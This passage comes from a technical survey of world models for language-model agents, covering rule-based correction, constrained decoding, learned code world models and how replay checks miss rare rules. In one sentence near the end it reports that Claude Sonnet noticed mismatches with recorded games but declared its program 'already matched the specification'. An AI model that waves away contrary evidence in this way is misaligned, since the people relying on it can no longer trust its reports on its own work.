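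| System | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all data, no rules | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned on selected data, no rules | 61.0% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuned on selected data, rules in the prompt | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| WALL-E-2.0-style feedback | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Rules alone | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| NeSyS with γ = 1 | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| NeSyS with adaptive γ | 82.7% | 83.7% |

Putting the rules in the prompt had almost no effect on these models, and feedback made the models perform worse than they did without rules. The rules alone outperformed every version of the language models alone. With γ = 1, adding the language model to the rules lowered accuracy because the model's confident mistakes outweighed the rules, so the adaptive factor is essential.

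The feedback result is only weak evidence about WALL-E itself. Zhao and colleagues built their own version, which they state is not an exact reproduction. It runs the rules on every candidate and puts up to five comments about each one into the prompt. They suggest that such a complicated prompt may have overwhelmed models of this size. WALL-E ran on much larger models that follow instructions better. Siyu Zhou and Tianyi Zhou worked on both projects, so the team knew the earlier method well, but no independent group has made the comparison.

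WebShop accounts for four fifths of NeSyS's average gain over full fine-tuning with Llama, and all of it with Qwen. NeSyS gained about 45 points there with either model. In the other two environments, it gained 7 and 4 points with Llama, while with Qwen it gained 2 points in ScienceWorld and lost 2 in PlanCraft.

The way the team made the questions probably contributed to this. The wrong options were mistakes that Llama 3.2 had made when it answered the same questions freely, so they were the kind of text to which a small language model assigns high probability. This would explain why several models scored zero on WebShop's search questions. It may also have helped the rules, since a rule could gain points just by matching the format of a real page. In PlanCraft, 286 of the 876 development questions had only one option, so if the test questions were similar, every method got about a third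 of the points automatically.

NeSyS's results reflect more than the knowledge GPT-5-mini put into the rules. GPT-5-mini averaged 70.2% when it answered the questions directly, well below NeSyS. NeSyS also still scored 87.1% in PlanCraft and 80.3% in WebShop when Qwen3-4B wrote its own rules.

With Llama fine-tuned on only 100 PlanCraft transitions, NeSyS scored 86.1%, compared with 87.7% for the version trained on 35% of the data. But the system still used all the development questions to write and select its rules, so it needed far more than 100 examples in total.

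The most realistic test had no multiple-choice options. A fine-tuned Llama model predicted the next page for each of up to ten buttons in WebShop. A program removed actions that would fail according to the rules, then ranked the rest by the predicted page's log-probability plus its rule scores. It passed the three best to a separate 7-billion-parameter agent, which made the final choice. The agent's average reward rose from 0.2755 to 0.3276, while the same procedure without rules did not improve it. The result is encouraging, but the test had 100 shopping sessions and one random seed, so some of the gain could be luck. The agent also received the ranking as text in its prompt and could ignore it.

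### Blocking impossible actions

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others. Suppose the language model in the wineglass example gives "putin" a probability of 0.90, "open" 0.06 and "walk" 0.04. No open container is nearby, so no possible action starts with "putin". The program removes it, which raises "open" to 0.60 and "walk" to 0.40. After the agent opens the dishwasher, the program updates the state and recalculates the permitted tokens, which now include "putin".

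This guarantees that every action is possible under the program's rules, but not that the plan achieves anything. For example, an agent could walk back and forth between two rooms without breaking a rule. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished homes, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| What constrains the plan | Goal reached | Plan runs to the end |
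|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct format only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Format, preconditions and goal, by blocking tokens | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| The same, by searching without a language model | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| The same, by looking ahead (Meta-Ctrl) | 90.4% | 97.7% |

When only the format was constrained, the language model tended to write the shortest valid output, which ran without errors but did nothing. Adding the preconditions and the goal as constraints solved most of the problem. But blocking tokens only removes choices that rule out a valid plan. It doesn't favor the remaining choices that leave many good ways to continue. Meta-Ctrl therefore multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of how likely the rest of the plan is to satisfy all the constraints.

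Computing that estimate for every token and every state of the home at once would take 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl checks the format token by token and the preconditions action by action, which reduces the memory needed to 1.6 gigabytes.

The simple search through possible actions in the fourth row, which uses no language model, came within 7 percentage points of the full system, so most of the improvement over the unconstrained model came from the constraints.

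### Exploring first, then planning

Meta-Ctrl's tests provided a description of the scene, but an agent in an unfamiliar home has to find out where the wineglass is. The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, from August 2026, does this in a separate exploration phase. A vision-language model receives first-person images and chooses its next action from a short list, such as going to the kitchen table, opening a cupboard or looking more closely. It also proposes facts, for example that the wineglass is on the table. A program accepts a fact only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction, such as briefly picking up the glass, support it.

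Exploration ends when the program has the facts it needs for the task or the agent runs out of steps. The result is a symbolic starting state in which the wineglass is on the kitchen table, the dishwasher is closed, and the agent's hand is empty.

The language model then plans from this state without any more images. A PDDL model of the environment determines which tokens are permitted, and Monte Carlo tree search decides among them. This method tries out many continuations of a plan and spends more time on the promising ones. At each step, the search chooses the permitted token v with the highest value of

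Q(v) + c · p(v) · √N / (1 + N(v)).

Q(v) measures how good the plans through token v have been so far, p(v) is the language model's probability for v after blocking, N is the number of visits to this point in the search, and N(v) is the number of times the search has chosen v there. The constant c controls how much the search explores. At first the search mostly follows the language model's probabilities, and as visits add up, the scores of the plans it has tried count for more. A plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets a negative score that depends on its length and on a standard planning program's estimate of how far it is from the goal.

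Albinhassan and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in the visual version of ALFWorld, where the agent sees images instead of text descriptions. "Direct" means a model looked at the current image and chose one action at a time.

| Method | Model | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Full system | Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
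| Full system | Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct | Qwen3.5-4B | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct | Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct | Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Exploration, then free reasoning | Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Exploration, then constraints only | Qwen3.5-27B | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Exploration, then search only | Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 29.2% |

Three models built for robots also chose actions directly, and the best of them scored 27.0% and 9.7%. In VirtualHome, either constraints or search was enough for the 27-billion-parameter model. ALFWorld required both because its plans are longer and involve more objects. With only constraints, the model could choose actions that were possible but made no progress toward the goal, while much of the search was wasted on impossible actions when there were no constraints.

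The full system also needed fewer images, four to six per task compared with 13 to 34 for the direct models, and generated up to four times fewer tokens than free reasoning.

These gaps are partly due to what the full system receives in advance. It has a PDDL model of all the actions, while the direct models have to work out the effects of their actions from images and short messages. A rule-based program also extracts the goal from the benchmark's formal annotations, so the success rates exclude failures from misunderstood instructions, which were the most common cause of failure in GAVEL. Since the second phase is an ordinary planning problem, a conventional planner might have solved it without a language model, but the comparisons don't include one.

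### When the constraint itself is wrong

Albinhassan and colleagues traced nearly all remaining failures to exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the starting state was incomplete or wrong. Only another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed even though the agent had a usable state. Exploration typically failed because the model overlooked small objects, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, or because the search ran out of steps before the agent had looked in the right place.

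The rules can be wrong too. In BEHAVIOR, an earlier version of the BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, Yidou-Weng and colleagues used fixed assumptions about which objects allow which actions, and these ruled out 17% of the correct reference plans. When the constraints made a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl fell back on checking only the format. This keeps the system from stopping completely, but it removes the guarantee in the cases where the rules are least reliable.

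A rule that is too loose can allow a plan that won't work. If the PDDL model omitted the precondition that the dishwasher must be open, the search could return a plan that puts the glass in without opening the dishwasher first. The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* doesn't observe the scene again while executing its finished plan, so it would not recover. Hard constraints are therefore better for rules that people have verified, and NeSyS's scores are better for rules that a language model has just written.

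Even perfect rules can do harm if the agent's believed state is wrong. Suppose the agent believes the dishwasher is open when it is closed. The program then permits putting the glass in, which will fail. It also blocks "open dishwasher", the one action that would help, because the rules allow opening only a closed dishwasher. Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest replacing the single believed state with a belief over several possible states. The program could then keep "open dishwasher" available while there was a real chance that the door was closed.

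## Can a program be the whole world model?

If a program can check, correct and constrain a language model's predictions, it may be simpler to let the program make all of them. The PDDL files described earlier already allow this, because a planner can compute an action's effects from the file without consulting a language model. But basic PDDL can only switch facts on and off. A code world model is an ordinary program, usually in Python, so it can also count, roll dice or calculate where a robot arm will end up. The language model writes the program in advance, and during planning the computer only has to run it. (Meta's model named CWM is a different thing: according to *Code World Model* (2026), a paper about video worlds, it is a language model trained on records of running Python programs.)

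### A game in five functions

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stone wins. This is a complete world model of the game:

```python
def initial_state():
    return {"stones": 5, "player": 0}

def legal_actions(s):
    return [n for n in (1, 2) if n <= s["stones"]]

def next_state(s, n):
    return {"stones": s["stones"] - n, "player": 1 - s["player"]}

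def is_over(s):
    return s["stones"] == 0

def rewards(s):      # the player who has just moved wins
    winner = 1 - s["player"]
    return [1 if p == winner else -1 for p in (0, 1)]
```

The program contains no advice on how to play, so a planner works that out by running the functions. Only eight games are possible from five stones, so the planner can try them all and find that the first player should take two. That leaves three stones, and whatever the opponent takes, the first player can take the rest.

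A card game needs more functions because the players can't see everything. One function returns what each player observes. Another takes one player's observations and generates a complete history of the game that fits them. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists both as required.

Most games have too many continuations to try them all, so the planner uses Monte Carlo tree search. To estimate how good a new position is, it can finish the game from there with random moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had their planner run 1,000 simulations before each move and, in most games, play ten random endings from each new position. If each ending takes 20 moves, choosing a single move can require 200,000 predictions. A language model that needed one second per prediction would take more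 than two days.

### Write, test and repair

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) described one of the first agents that learn such a program from experience. WorldCoder first takes at least ten actions and records the transitions. GPT-4 reads a sample of them and writes one function to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. The system then does a replay check by running both functions on every recorded transition. If a prediction is wrong, the system gives GPT-4 that transition to help it debug the code. The system usually repairs the version that correctly predicts the most transitions, but it sometimes chooses one it has repaired less often, in case the leading version can't be fixed.

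Many programs can pass a replay check. Before the agent has ever reached its goal, even a program that predicts no reward for anything fits the record perfectly, and it gives the planner no reason to prefer one action over another. WorldCoder therefore adds an optimism constraint. There must be some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ for which

sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every i, and R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) > 0,

where T is the program's transition function, R is its reward function and s₀ is the starting state. The last step must also reach the goal. In other words, the agent has to believe in at least one way to succeed.

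For example, an agent with the goal "open the door with the key" may never have touched the key. To satisfy the constraint, GPT-4 might guess that touching the key earns a reward. The agent walks to the key and earns nothing, so the guess fails the next replay check and GPT-4 has to write another. The wrong guess still helps, because the agent needed to go to the key anyway.

Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the largest number of actions needed to get from any state to any other by the shortest path. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one could contradict a model that fits all the others. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect, that the program always satisfies both constraints, and that the true rules are among the programs the agent can consider.

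In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its program within the first 50 actions, and the program also worked on levels with more boxes. An agent that used the language model to choose each move solved only 15% of the basic levels. Sokoban was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, so the team added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder learned this rule too. Its planner, rather than its program, caused it to fail on levels with five or more boxes.

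WorldCoder also learned household tasks in ALFWorld, including cooling food, with a program of more than 250 lines. It learned from its mistakes that a closed fridge can't cool anything. Without the optimism constraint, it never earned a reward on these tasks. The agent received the state as a list of facts instead of the game's sentences, which avoided much of the difficulty of a real kitchen. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

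Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues developed the idea independently in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). Their method, GIF-MCTS, uses tree search both to write the program and to plan with it. At each branch, the language model can keep the first lines of a version and rewrite the rest, improve a version after seeing one of its wrong predictions, or fix a version that crashes. The search spends more time on branches whose programs predict more of the record correctly.

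The team tested GIF-MCTS on 18 standard control tasks. For each task, the language model received a written description and usually ten recorded runs. In the table, accuracy is the share of correct predictions, with equal weight given to the next state, the reward and whether the run has ended. A return of 0 means the agent did no better than random actions, and 1 means it did as well as the same planner using the real environment.

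| Language model | Type of action | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | separate choices | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | separate choices | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, 70B | continuous forces | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | continuous forces | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Both language models are long out of date, but better coding alone may not remove the difference between the two types of task. The continuous tasks depend on complex physics, and a short description of a walking robot doesn't contain the equations that govern its joints.

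Return was also always lower than accuracy, often because the programs mispredicted the rare states in which a run ends. In another game, about fighting monsters, a program with 71% accuracy got a return of only 0.31. After more repairs, its accuracy reached 100% and its return reached 1.

### Does the program beat a language model that plays directly?

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that no language model could have seen them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received each game's rules in ordinary language and five recorded matches, and wrote a program to simulate the game. Each recorded transition tested the program's states, legal moves and rewards. For the five games without hidden information, the programs passed all the tests after an average of 2 to 17 calls to Gemini and correctly predicted at least 99.9% of transitions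 in new matches.

The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which had the same rules and recordings but chose its moves directly. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches each. A player forfeits by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one.

| Game | Hidden information? | Program won | Gemini won | Program won by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
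| Backgammon | no | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Connect four | no | 100% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | no | 91% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Generalised chess (new) | no | 100% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Quadranto (new) | yes | 83% | 13% | 8% |
| Hand of war (new) | yes | 34% | 59% | 8% |

According to the abstract, the method outperforms or matches Gemini in nine of the ten games, but this count includes wins by forfeit. Gemini lost every backgammon match by forfeit, so that result is not evidence of better strategy. Connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe provide much better evidence that search helps, because nearly all those matches ended normally.

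Gemini also had to work out the legal moves from the rules, because the game interface did not list them. A much smaller program that only listed legal moves might have closed part of the gap. Snorkel AI's *Code world models and autoharness for LLM agents*, a talk by a member of the team, describes a similar compromise, in which the system learns code that helps the language model play but does not learn a full world model.

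The other three games, bargaining, Leduc poker and gin rummy, end in scores. The program did clearly better than Gemini in bargaining, averaging 8.9 points to 4.0. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, it was ahead on average, but the results varied widely. In gin rummy, it won because Gemini forfeited almost every match. After 500 calls to Gemini, the gin rummy program still predicted only about 75% of transitions correctly, and it lost on average to an opponent that chose random legal moves. Five recorded games apparently don't illustrate gin rummy's multi-step scoring phase well enough.

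Lehrach and colleagues also had each program play against a planner that used the game's true code. They describe the two as similarly good in games without hidden information, but in their own results for backgammon, which is one of these games, the learned program won only 7.5% of matches, even though its code had predicted 99.9% of test transitions correctly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that accuracy on random play does not guarantee good play.

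### Guessing the hidden cards

Suppose two players each draw one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A player who holds the king knows only that the opponent has the jack or the queen. Ordinary tree search can't start from this position because it needs the full state.

Information-set Monte Carlo tree search begins each simulation by sampling a possible state. In a card game, the opponent might have the queen in one simulation and the jack in the next. The planner then averages the results over all the states that look the same to the player, so it can't choose one move against a queen and another against a jack.

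Gemini writes an inference function to supply these samples. The function takes everything a player has seen and done and returns a possible history of the whole game, including the deal. A test runs this history through the world model and checks that the player would have seen the same things. This ensures that the sampled history is possible, but not that the function samples each possibility with the right probability. In the three-card game, a function that always gave the opponent the queen would pass every test, although the jack is just as likely before the opponent acts.

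In the results above, the recorded games revealed all the cards afterwards, which Lehrach and colleagues call an "open deck". With a "closed deck", Gemini never sees the hidden cards, even in the recordings, so no test can compare the program's hidden states with the real ones. The remaining tests check that the program runs without errors and that the inference function agrees with the world model. The inference function turns observations into a history, and the world model must turn that history back into the same observations. Two wrong functions could agree, but the written rules and the required program structure make this less likely.

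Inference got worse under these conditions, with the share of tests passed on new games of bargaining falling from 100% to 67%. The win rate fell from 83% to 70% in Quadranto but rose from 34% to 47.5% in Hand of war, perhaps because Gemini was free to invent a simpler hidden state.

### Why one large program fails in a messy world

A board game has a short rulebook, but dozens of mechanisms interact in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over a skull to reach a key. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that WorldCoder's program for this game had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and sometimes included the ability to fire bullets, which doesn't exist in the game. A single program has to get all the mechanisms right at once, and the system can't keep the good parts while giving less weight to the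 bad ones.

PoE-World instead has a language model write hundreds of small programs, called experts. One might contain the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing LEFT on a platform sets the horizontal velocity to −2. The system turns each expert's answer into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value. If an expert has no prediction for some property, it gives every value the same probability. The combined prediction for the next observation o is

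p(o) ∝ p₁(o)^θ₁ × p₂(o)^θ₂ × … × pₙ(o)^θₙ,

where θᵢ is the weight of expert i and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the following example, a player presses LEFT while standing against a wall. Expert A, with a weight of 1, is the rule for LEFT. Expert B, with a weight of 2, predicts that a player against a wall stops. The wall rule and all the numbers are invented.

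| Velocity | Expert A | Expert B | A × B² | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| +2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Away from the wall, expert B gives each velocity the same probability, so it cancels out and the combined prediction matches expert A's, so neither expert needs an exception for the other.

The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, then deletes experts with very low weights, which removes invented abilities such as the bullets. As with NeSyS's rule scores, an expert can be partly wrong and still be useful.

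Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World less than a minute of recorded play from Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player never reached the key, and up to 3,000 further steps of practice. Its program for the game grew to more than 4,000 lines. Using this program, the agent reached the key and scored 100 points. A language model that played directly, a standard learning algorithm with 20 million steps, and WorldCoder all scored zero. The PoE-World agent also succeeded on a rearranged level it had never seen.

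However, PoE-World predicted all the objects correctly in only 31% of random frames from the original level, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, and only five of its nine attempts to plan a route to the key succeeded. Without hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, only two of nine succeeded, although prediction accuracy was almost the same. In Pong, PoE-World lost by an average of 12 points and WorldCoder by 17, while the learning algorithm won by 17 after its 20 million steps.

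### Laws from one life

PoE-World's experts came from more than 30 types of prompt, each tailored to a mechanism the researchers already knew about. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) introduced OneLife, which uses one general prompt and learns from a single episode without rewards or goals. A language model explores the game with only general hints, such as that games of this kind may contain enemies and materials to collect. OneLife compares the states before and after each step, and a language model writes a law for each change.

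Each law has a precondition and an effect. For example, a law might apply whenever a zombie is near the player, and predict that the zombie will probably move closer. OneLife combines laws with the same kind of weighted product, but for each property it includes only the laws whose preconditions hold and that predict something about that property. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, the system adjusts the weights of the two movement laws and leaves those of the crafting laws unchanged.

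Khan and colleagues tested OneLife in a version of Crafter, the survival game on which Mars is based, that provides the complete state as structured text. The task was to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where the wrong ones broke a rule of the game. The team reports that OneLife did better than its baseline, which fitted weights with PoE-World's method, in 16 of 23 scenarios.

| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
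|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.32 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.26 |
| PoE-World's weights | 10.8% | 0.35 |
| OneLife without weights | 13.0% | 0.43 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.48 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if the true state comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on. OneLife often ranked the true state near the top, but it ranked a wrong state first in more than four fifths of cases. Small laws are easier to learn than one large program, but the best of these models still modeled most situations poorly. OneLife could still be useful for choosing between plans, because its simulations correctly identified the better of two strategies in several multi-step tasks.

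### From images to equations

GIF-MCTS had much trouble with continuous physical laws, such as those a robot arm follows. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) argues that a language model should write only the form of a law, not its constants. The system turns each image into a scene graph with objects, positions and angles. From recorded sequences of these graphs, a language model proposes six programs with different kinds of law. An ordinary optimiser then fits each program's constants, and the system keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on recordings not used for fitting.

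One of the tests involves an arm with two links. The position of its fingertip depends on the angles of both joints:

x = L₁ cos α + L₂ cos(α + β)
y = L₁ sin α + L₂ sin(α + β)

L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the links, and α and β are the angles of the first joint and the elbow. With Qwen3.5, an open language model, VisualPatchWorld found this law and estimated the link lengths to within 3%. None of the programs written by six earlier methods, including WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS and PoE-World, used a sine or cosine. These programs typically moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, an error that changing their constants cannot correct.

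Recordings often contain too little evidence to identify the right law, so the language model first writes 24 general mechanisms, such as friction and jointed chains, without seeing the task. For contact between objects, it also writes small physics routines and repairs them until they pass tests, such as checking that objects do not sink into each other. The planner then uses the finished program for model-predictive control. The next table shows the share of goals reached. VisualPatchWorld used Qwen3.5. The row for earlier code methods gives the best result on each task across six methods and three language models. LeWM is a neural world model that learns from images.

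| World model | Input | Navigate two rooms | Two-link arm | Move a cube | Push a T-shaped block | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts no change | exact state | 5.2% | 16.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Best earlier code method for each task | exact state | 96.0% | 49.6% | 80.8% | 23.2% | 62.4% |
| VisualPatchWorld | exact state | 94.4% | 100.0% | 80.8% | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| VisualPatchWorld | images | 94.8% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% |
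| LeWM | images | 87% | 86% | 74% | 96% | 85.8% |
| True simulator | exact state | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 96.2% |

Over three runs with exact states, VisualPatchWorld averaged 91.8%. When it learned from exact states but planned from live images, it averaged 90.8%. The results depended heavily on the language model. With the other two models that Bai and Xiong tested, the averages were 76.9% and 81.5%. VisualPatchWorld's lead over LeWM is small, and each system used its own planner. LeWM was much better at pushing the block, the task that depends most on contact.

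The program learned the physics from data, but people built much of the vision system. The tools that turn images into scene graphs were adapted to these tasks and already used the arm's geometry to recover its joint angles. For the cube, the system needed a small neural network trained on 50 recorded runs. PoE-World has a similar limitation because its object detector needed manual corrections for each Atari game, which is why the team tested only two.

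VisualPatchWorld also can't learn what the recordings don't show. Only 21 of the 892 recorded steps in the two-room task touched a wall, so the learned wall was wrong and some plans went through it. In the arm task, two runs found the same law with nearly the same constants, but only one included the limit on how far the elbow can bend. When the team removed the limit from that program, success fell to 82.8%, but the prediction error barely changed because the recorded arm rarely bent that far.

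### A complete program or a corrected language model?

WALL-E needed only eleven rules for ALFWorld because its language model predicted everything else. WorldCoder's program for similar tasks was more than 250 lines long, because a program can't predict anything its code leaves out. This limitation matters little for a board game, because the rulebook covers everything.

A complete program makes predictions much faster than a language model. Dainese and colleagues measured speedups of between ten thousand and a million times on the same predictions. This speed makes deep search possible, whereas WALL-E's agent looks only one step ahead in ALFWorld. It also makes the program useful for training. In a test by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, a learning algorithm that first trained inside PoE-World's program needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without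 that training.

The costs also arise at different times. WorldCoder spent about 400,000 tokens, or $15, on learning Sokoban and then needed no further language model calls to play it. WALL-E used 59,000 tokens for each diamond-tool task in Minecraft, so seven tasks would take about as many. The environments differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Writing a program is worthwhile if the agent will plan in the same environment many times and the language model can get the program right. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that the repeated writing and repairing can be expensive, and in gin rummy 500 calls did not produce a usable program.

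Open-ended text is the hardest case for a complete program. To predict the next page of an online store, the program would need the store's catalogue and search engine, while a language model can at least write a plausible page. AutoWebWorld, a system by Li and colleagues, models websites as sets of fixed states and transitions, so a program can compute the result of every click exactly. But this works because the system generates the websites itself. For a real store, a language model still has to predict the text, and code can check the parts that follow fixed rules, as NeSyS does in WebShop.

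## How can one tell whether the model is right?

A world model written as code can run without errors, reproduce every recorded transition, and still be wrong in the situations its planner will reach. Each of these needs a separate test: whether the code runs, whether it matches the recordings, and whether it is right in those situations. Suppose an agent has cooled dozens of lettuces in a fridge but has never opened the freezer. A language model then writes a program in which a freezer cools food just as a fridge does, only faster. The program runs and reproduces every recorded transition, because none involves the freezer. But a planner looking for the quickest plan will choose the freezer and ruin the lettuce.

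Such errors can harm planning even when they are rare, because the planner picks the option with the best predicted result, and an option can rank first because its prediction is wrong.

### One missing rule

Javier Aguilar Martín measured how much harm a single error can do in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (July 2026). He started with the generalised chess of Lehrach and colleagues, in which two players on a 5-by-5 board try to capture each other's general. He then added a rule that if both generals remain after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game is a draw.

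Random players usually lose a general early, so the new rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). The rule decided about half of the games between planners, which protect their generals.

To measure how much the missing rule alone weakens play, Aguilar Martín wrote a world model by hand that lacked the rule but had no other errors. A planner using this model played 2,400 games against the same planner with the complete rules and won 40.4% of them, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the complete rules, the figure was 49.5%. Leaving out the rule therefore lowered the win rate by 9.1 percentage points. The difference varied between runs, but its 95% confidence interval, 6.5 to 11.7 points, is well above zero.

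This hand-built model stands in for the programs that a language model writes when the rulebook is incomplete. Aguilar Martín also tested such programs directly, using 20 that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from a rulebook that omitted the new rule. For ten of them, the recorded games included a game that the omitted rule had decided, and all ten programs failed the replay check. Nine of the other ten passed with 100% accuracy but won only 34.5% of their games. They did even worse than the hand-built model, presumably because they contained other small errors.

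Programs like these were more than 98% accurate on the states their planners visited during search. The missing rule affected less than 1% of those states, so it hardly changed the average accuracy, but the affected states determined who won.

### How likely is a replay check to miss a rule?

Let r be the chance that one random game triggers the missing rule. The game fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r. If the replay check uses N independent random games, the chance that none of them triggers the rule is (1 − r)ᴺ. In that case the program passes, and its planner pays the play cost. The expected loss is therefore

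danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

With a play cost of 0.091 and r = 0.025, this gives:

| Random games in the check | Chance that none triggers the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The second column is exact for independent games, but the play cost has to be measured in experiments. Aguilar Martín proves that it is at most the chance that the planner's search ever reaches a state the program gets wrong. The law also assumes that if the rule appears in a program's data, the program will either learn it or fail the check.

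Nobody can calculate r for a rule they don't know is missing, but a related result doesn't require r. If someone finishes the program first, then tests it on N new random games and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of all random games would reveal one. For 100 games, that limit is 3%, so the program could still be missing a rule that comes up in 2.5% of random games. The result doesn't hold if the language model used the same games to repair its program.

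Simple board games seem to have few rules that are both rare and important. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four, and every one that strongly affected play also came up in at least 12% of random games. A check with 40 games would almost certainly detect a rule that common. In small games with complete rules, every program that passed the replay check was also right on the states its planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he confirmed this for all 5,478 reachable states.

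The chess rule therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. Household tasks may be more vulnerable than Connect Four, because random actions rarely complete several useful steps in a row. An agent that acts at random may never put a full pan into a hot oven, while a planner with a recipe will at once.

### Why more examples did not repair the program

If no recorded game triggers the rule, a program with the rule and one without it make the same predictions for every recorded transition, so no learner can choose between them from the data alone.

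But the language models failed even when the data contained the rule. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini the incomplete rulebook and up to 200 random games, with new games in every round of repair. The chance that none of 200 random games contains the rule is below 1%. None of the 120 resulting programs included the rule.

He then found that the error messages in his test broke off after 200 characters and never included the correct outcomes, so the language models had little chance of seeing what was wrong. He fixed the messages and repeated the test with 12 programs. The messages now included the fact that a player with more pieces had won where the program predicted a draw. The language models fixed every error except this one in nine programs, and their repairs damaged the rest of the program in the other three. Adding positions that could never occur in a real game was worse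 still, reducing the accuracy of GPT-5.4's program to 0.4%.

When the rulebook included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models translate written rules into code instead of inferring rules from data. In a small additional test, Claude Sonnet noticed the mismatches but decided that predicting a draw "already matched the specification".

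This can't be true of language models in general, because WorldCoder learned from experience how its modified teleporters worked. A more likely explanation is that language models tend not to add to a rulebook that seems complete. If so, whoever writes an agent's rules should state which parts may be missing.

### Testing where the planner goes

Games between competent players quickly reveal the missing chess rule. When Aguilar Martín added some of these games to the replay check, the program's accuracy fell from 100% to 99.96%, which fails a check that allows no errors.

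A second hand-built example, the game Beacon, shows how few such games a check may need. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves in a row to survive to the last round, where each guesses the other's type. Each safe move reveals the player's type to the opponent. Two random players both reach the last round in one of 65,536 games, but competent players always do.

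Aguilar Martín wrote a program that inferred the opponent's type correctly until the last round and then reversed it. A check with 2,000 random games found no mistakes in 8,156 inferences, but the program then lost all 1,200 of its matches. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners, the check found four mistakes and rejected the program.

The planners in that one game used the true rules, but a planner with a wrong model may avoid the states in which the error would show. WALL-E's rule against gathering at night makes the agent avoid such states. Someone testing a household robot would therefore need a trusted simulator or a person to demonstrate the task. Even a good demonstration covers only the states on its own path, so another competent strategy could still lead to an untested error.

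Even a check with perfect coverage misses errors in facts it doesn't compare. In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. The rulebook didn't mention this restriction. The program predicted the result of every move correctly, but its predictions of what the players could see were right only 2% of the time. A replay check that compares complete states can't detect this error, because hiding a square from the players doesn't change what is on the board.

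### Valid models of the wrong game

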